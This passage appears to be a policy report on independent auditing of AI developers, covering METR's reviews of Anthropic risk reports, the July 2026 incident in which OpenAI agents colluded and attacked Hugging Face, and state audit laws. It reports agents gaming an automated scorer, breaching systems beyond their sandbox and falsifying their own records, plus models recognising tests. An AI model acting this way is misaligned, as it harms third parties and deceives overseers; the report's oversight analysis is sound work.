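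METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests in March to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages and attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, but judged that disclosing the five passages would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk.

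These tests let readers learn whether a redacted passage would matter to them. But they apply only to text that the company wrote into its report and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included it. A company could therefore get a favorable review of its redactions by leaving awkward facts out of the draft.

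In that correspondence, Anthropic told METR about problems with an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The experiment's methods were flawed, and the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

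METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise the artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

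Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's comments, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, which keeps the first draft's faults on record, and recommends that readers use the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, deals with a different danger. A model able to do research without people could speed up the development of weapons, or of AI itself. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. Its argument ran as follows:

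1. The model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe through automated research was therefore very low.

The rest depended on the first step, which Anthropic could no longer test well because the model had reached the top of the scale on most tests of independent work. The company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

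The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven people chose the lowest answer Anthropic offered, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

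METR's most basic objection is that people who saw a 1 per cent chance and people who saw a 45 per cent chance that a model will be able to do a researcher's job within three months would both have chosen the lowest answer. A 45 per cent chance would be alarming, and nobody would call the resulting risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

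The follow-up may also have introduced bias, because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It would not have learned whether some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question and would have given a higher figure on reflection. Employees may also feel more pressure to give the company's preferred answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR rated this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

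The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling in or out "ASL-4", its name for the stricter set of safeguards that a more capable model would require. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that this framing nudged people towards low answers. It would also have liked more than 16 respondents, and more detail on what access they had to the model and for how long. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

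The argument also had problems that better answers would not have fixed. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the direction of the research, research could move dramatically faster without being fully automated. METR pointed out that this might bring the same dangers. METR also thought Anthropic should have argued explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. It considered this likely, but said it lacked the expertise to investigate it in fields such as biological weapons.

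### A true conclusion from weak evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately supplied some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to reach its verdict. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

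A conclusion can be correct even when the evidence offered for it is weak. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment will read the correct time, but has no good reason to trust the clock. To judge whether evidence supports a conclusion, it helps to ask how likely the same evidence would have been if the conclusion were false.

An example with invented figures shows how little the survey could establish. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the model could soon replace a researcher at 20 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance that all 16 employees would choose the lowest answer if the model couldn't do this, and a 60 per cent chance if it could, because anyone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would choose that answer too. A unanimous result would then lower the reader's estimate only from 20 to 14 per cent. Now suppose the chance of months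 of public use passing without a credible report of automated research is 95 per cent if the model lacks the ability, but only 5 per cent if it has it. The absence of such a report would then lower the estimate from 14 per cent to below 1 per cent.

The weakness of the original evidence matters even though the conclusion was probably right. The most reassuring evidence came from months of public use, which Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model. A model used only inside the company would never produce such evidence. A more capable successor might also produce the same survey result, since the survey would not have been a reliable warning of danger. METR's verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had developed by then.

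### The answer that was missing

Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was also inaccurate, because one of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question again. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the person did not answer no to the question Anthropic asked. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) described the error as counting a missing response as a negative one.

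Anthropic disclosed in the model's public system card that five people first gave higher answers and that it had contacted them. A careful reader might have wondered about the follow-up, as METR did in March. But readers couldn't have learned of the missing answer from the system card, because Anthropic described the five as if all of them had clarified their views. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, and learned otherwise only from correspondence with Anthropic during the later review.

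One missing answer out of 16 changes the result very little, and Anthropic supplied the fact that exposed the mistake, but the case still illustrates what access adds. Someone reading the risk report could criticise the survey's size or how Anthropic used it, but would have had to accept the count. To check the count, an auditor needs the individual responses, preferably with the original and revised answers side by side. METR received the questions and summaries of the follow-ups, so it could not have fully checked the count either.

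METR gave Anthropic its original review on 27 April, along with an updated version that assumed the company would correct the report. In the updated version, METR dropped its criticisms of the missing answer and of Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question. It kept its objections to the survey itself, because correcting the report could not change the questions employees had answered. METR published on 8 May, nine weeks after starting the review. A review that takes that long can improve the next risk report but will usually come too late to affect decisions about the model it covers.

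### Four companies, and the right to leave quietly

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly could have done so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more freedom than reviewers of Anthropic had that spring, when the company held a veto over the reviews. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and the pilot's other terms support that statement.

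Any company could leave the pilot for any reason, without the public learning that it had taken part, until it approved the release of its non-public information. By then, METR had written each company a private report assessing its risks, so a company that disliked its assessment could withdraw. The published report could therefore have left out the companies with the worst results, and readers would have had no way to tell. Nothing suggests that this happened.

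METR needed to persuade companies to join a process that none of them had tried before, and it may have had to let them leave silently. Publishing the list of participants at the start of the pilot would have preserved most of the appeal. A company could still have left without explaining why, but people would have noticed that it had left. METR's spring reviews of Anthropic's reports had a similar safeguard. Anthropic could veto the result, but METR could announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

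The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of several details that supported its main points. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic marked every cut in its own report where it occurred. Marking each gap takes a company very little effort and lets readers see where they are relying on the reviewer.

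METR acknowledged with unusual frankness that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the terms it offered and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

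Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is ordinary caution, provided that the reviewer treats flattering claims the same way. Avoiding comparisons between companies is more clearly harmful. If one company monitored its agents far less than the other three, customers and regulators would want to know which one, and naming it would give it a strong reason to improve. METR is funded by donations, but it also depends on developers for some of the model access and computing credit that it uses for research outside these reviews. Readers know about these pressures only because METR disclosed them. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't measure how much the pressures mattered.

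METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but its home page listed no second report on 5 December.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its August risk report without an outside review. Mowshowitz noted at the time that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, and said he would at minimum ask for one next time. METR has since reviewed two of the report's sections.

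The first review, published on 20 October, covers misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic gave it employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

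For the second review, published on 5 November, METR had the private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In this review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research by mid-July. The private version helps explain the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic described its research as less than twice as fast as before. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

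The public sentence was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for a gap of 0.03 to mean anything, and Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of that speed. Readers would have inferred from the public report that the company was safely below the threshold, but from the private one that it was roughly at it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

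As with the survey, the public summary was more reassuring than the material behind it, and only someone with private access could see the difference. Two examples from one company don't establish a habit, and Anthropic let METR see the evidence in both cases. But the examples do suggest an easy check for any reviewer, which is to compare each of the few sentences most readers will remember with the passage, table or answers it summarises.

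### More access, more redactions

Alongside that review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of research at the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

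That reason is serious, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research might help its rivals do the same, which few people worried about the pace of AI would welcome. Withholding that account also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell how much each consideration influenced a given cut. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

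The public evidence leaves much room for disagreement. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR said readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

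Anthropic's earlier restraint with redactions now looks less generous than it seemed, because METR then had only a report and some answers to work from and knew little that the company needed to keep from competitors. Once METR had training metrics and forecasts, it could not publish its best evidence. Deeper access probably gave METR a sounder view of the risk but left everyone else less able to judge whether METR was right. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed, which would reveal nothing new to Anthropic's competitors.

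In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment would not have happened without them. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had most of the same evidence.

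METR has also been testing safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* include an exercise from October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, and it has since investigated the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. Attacking a monitoring system can disprove claims about it that a reviewer who only read the developer's description could at most find unconvincing.

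Many claims in risk reports, such as Anthropic's "very low", are too vague to test in this way. Cotra, giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. In its March review, METR had already complained that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If a company wrote down before release that its model would fail at a particular week-long research project, an outside team could test that prediction by giving the model the project.

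## Investigations after incidents, on the developer's terms

An incident can test a developer's claims more severely than any planned exercise, but outsiders learn from it only if they get the evidence. The developer may not have noticed the incident, or may have noticed it and not disclosed it. It may show investigators only some of its evidence, and its records may be wrong. Incidents in 2026 raised all four problems.

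The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had been given exercises with no valid solution. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

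### What the developer had not noticed

OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on the 19th, staff found evidence against their own agents on the 20th, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on the 21st. If an auditor had asked OpenAI on 15 July for a list of recent incidents, OpenAI could have answered honestly and still left out the worst one.

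Some people at OpenAI had already seen parts of the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that others were reaching the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents using such a board and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

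METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. With a shared log, the staff who handled the June alert could have looked up the May observation. They might still have let the evaluation run, but an auditor could later have seen what they knew when they decided.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. They were running without Anthropic's usual misuse filters and monitoring, which may help explain why nobody noticed at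 the time.

An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six incidents. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare incidents, and an automated search through every stored run is better. An auditor can test such a search by adding a few runs known to have gone wrong and checking whether it finds them.

Finding the runs doesn't show why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful act alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The obvious benign explanation here is that the model had been told it was in a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried on with its task even after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Anthropic has asked METR to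 investigate the incidents independently. An outside team could test the benign explanation by repeating the exercise in a safe copy of the environment, with and without telling the model that everything is simulated.

The embedded evaluators that Apollo Research recommends would have had a better chance of hearing about OpenAI's June alert, and might have questioned the decision to continue. But they would still depend on the company's monitoring and couldn't review activity that nobody had recorded.

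### What the developer did not pass on

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

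These dates don't show whether OpenAI kept quiet for three months or was unaware of the breach for most of that time. An auditor would need to know when someone at the company first recognised it, and who decided when to tell Australia. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would address silence, but it needs to come with a duty to search for them. If the deadline runs only from when a company recognises an incident, a company that searches its records less will have less to report.

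Outsiders can also learn about a problem from employees, provided the employees know what they are allowed to say. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

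Both accounts could be partly true, since a policy on sensitive information could easily cover what an employee tells an outside evaluator. To judge between them, an outsider would need the policy, the messages, and a sense of how OpenAI had treated similar conversations. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whichever account is right, an employee who can't tell whether a frank answer to METR could get them fired will probably give a more guarded one.

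That matters for the embedded assessments OpenAI announced five weeks later, which rely partly on conversations with staff. A sensible remedy would be a written agreement between the company and the evaluator, made before work begins, on what employees may discuss and with whom. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for an answer within those limits. The agreement would also protect real secrets, because employees would know what they could not discuss.

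### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. The investigations would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

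The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on the narrower kind of investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, for six days over three visits. The table compares METR's proposal with the access they had.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too |
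| See complete records of the incident | About 80 transcripts at first and about 1,300 in the end, nearly all from 7 July or later |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain models without parts of it | Outside the scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the scope |

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are reasonable for a study of that attack, but they exclude the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May. They also exclude the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and, according to Axios,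 were able to read 956 stored secrets.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and their collaboration, and closely resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercise itself had contributed. The scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how good its own inquiry was.

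This choice of questions affected what the public could learn about blame. The investigators concluded that impossible exercises, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the total, had led agents to look for ways to cheat. They could not investigate how OpenAI's training had made the agents willing to do so. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that training may have encouraged the behaviour, since some models had received rewards after using unintended methods, but nobody outside the company checked how much of the behaviour this explains.

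The data changed a great deal between visits. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit and began by supplying transcripts that its staff had selected. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. To test how complete the set was, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found it for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

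For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the final set covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. They learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the records. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have missed one of their most important findings. Other auditors can use the same test, since it needs only two sets of records that should match.

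OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could publish. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, much as Anthropic could in the planned review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the data.

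Critics thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why no outsiders were investigating the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI could delete passages and decide whether to invite anyone next time. Some wanted investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

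The investigators respond that OpenAI invited them back twice, gave them broader data, and answered their questions openly at a very busy time. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. It did produce facts that OpenAI's own account left out. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents, while the outside report at least describes the instructions, which told agents to use only one specified route to a solution.

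The return visits address the complaint about data well but the complaint about scope poorly, because the investigators came back to the same seven questions and the same dates. Their right to describe the terms may have helped them get more data, since a company has a reason to fill gaps in the evidence if it expects investigators to report them publicly. The investigators said in each of their first two drafts that the evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back each time.

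That kind of pressure has limits. The need to keep developers cooperating affected some drafting and redaction decisions, as it did in METR's report on the four companies. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders after an incident. Investigators would have less reason to worry about that if companies had to admit them.

Public authorities have begun to use or consider stronger powers. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Invitations are weaker than subpoenas, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined one to appear at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to the subcommittee's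 chairman, cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president did appear, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). However, METR's own investigators had worked within limits set by OpenAI when they examined the Hugging Face attack.

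With a subpoena, investigators can obtain documents from May or late July that the agreement excluded, but lawyers may then advise employees to say as little as possible. The investigators at OpenAI benefited from researchers who were willing to explain how they had assembled the data. An official investigation would need people with METR's technical skills, and the developer's employees would need to be able to talk to them without fear of dismissal.

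### Records the agents had falsified

Even complete access would have left investigators with some false records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had faked. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the investigators' automated search missed some cases. The agents seem to have faked entries to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, but the faked entries could mislead human investigators too.

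All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler ones but found none, and argue that if agents had hidden some fakes completely, some partly successful attempts should have turned up too. That is reasonable, but it can't rule out a fake good enough to leave no trace. OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule that out either.

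The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the participants. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would be a useful check, especially on the passages the first model classed as harmless.

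Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, proposes that developers treat everything an agent produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display this material as carefully as any other critical security system. In practice, this means keeping the lasting copy of a log where no agent can reach it, even one that has taken over the machine it runs on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes what developers should keep and give investigators on request, including activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

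A victim's records can serve as another check, because the developer doesn't control them. Hugging Face published a technical account with evidence from its systems on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator can look for those actions in OpenAI's transcripts, and any that are missing suggest the transcripts are incomplete or falsified. This check covers only what happened on Hugging Face's machines. Investigators have to rely on OpenAI's records for the agents' reasoning and for the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

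## What laws and pledges require of auditors

METR's reviewers at Anthropic and the investigators who studied OpenAI's agents had access only because the companies granted it. Legislators have started to require some outside checks. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit. A European code calls for outside testing of the most capable models, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

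| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 (California); 1 January 2027 (New York) | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | September 2026; auditors hired by 31 December |
| Who needs an outside check | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | The six companies that signed |
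| Standard | The act's requirements, including compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, if it hires an auditor | Risk criteria that the developer writes and justifies | Internal standards due in January 2027 |
| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | No right of access for auditors | Adequate access to the model | No published terms |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, which also pays | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The company |
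| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Frameworks and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | No promise to publish the audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### The Illinois audit

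The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year need an audit. A developer with billions from investors but almost no sales would not need one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. From then on, these developers must hire an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report could appear well after January 2028.

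The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which lists ten subjects a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The section also requires the developer to follow its framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's rewording of its weapons threshold would probably count as a material change.

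The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This may be auditors' best chance to check evidence as well as procedure. For example, an Illinois auditor would have a legal reason to ask for the individual answers behind Anthropic's inaccurate summary of its employee survey, though one missing answer is probably not a material error.

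The auditor's right of access covers unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. "Materials" clearly includes documents, but it might not include interviews with staff or time with an unreleased model. The act has no procedure for settling disputes over what is "reasonably necessary", but the auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, so the auditor could reveal a refusal there.

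The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the act doesn't define the term. The rule would surely exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. Accenture is a harder case because it is a major customer of Anthropic, which a court might regard as ordinary business or as a disqualifying interest.

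Illinois already divides the cost of administering the act among the large developers. It could have collected auditors' fees the same way and assigned the auditors itself, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but mostly not for AI safety evaluation. They must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

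Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. If they ask for the full report, the developer can still make the same redactions. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

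Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion in revenue. A large company could easily treat that as a cost of doing business. It would probably worry more about an auditor's signed, published report of a serious lapse.

A developer may comply with a federal standard instead of the act if Illinois officials have designated that standard as equivalent. The standard must require independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those in the act, so a voluntary pledge is unlikely to qualify.

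### Frameworks and incident reports without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for the Illinois act. Since January 2026, the California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Latham & Watkins confirm that neither law has an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use many.

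The incident rules in Illinois and California set reporting deadlines, but their narrow definitions of a critical incident would limit what an auditor could learn from the reports. In both states, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

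OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so deception is the most plausible ground for treating the attack as a reportable incident. The exercise tested hacking rather than deception, but the agents seem to have faked records to fool the automated scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring. The June break-in to the Australian Medicare portal seems even less likely to qualify. An auditor who asked only for the incidents a company had reported to the state could miss both, so the request should also cover the company's internal incident log.

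Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that finds out late can therefore still report on time. But its framework must describe how it identifies such incidents, and the state can fine it for not following that description. This creates a limited duty to look for incidents, which the annual audit would cover.

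### Registering the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California approved two laws about auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Senate Bill 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

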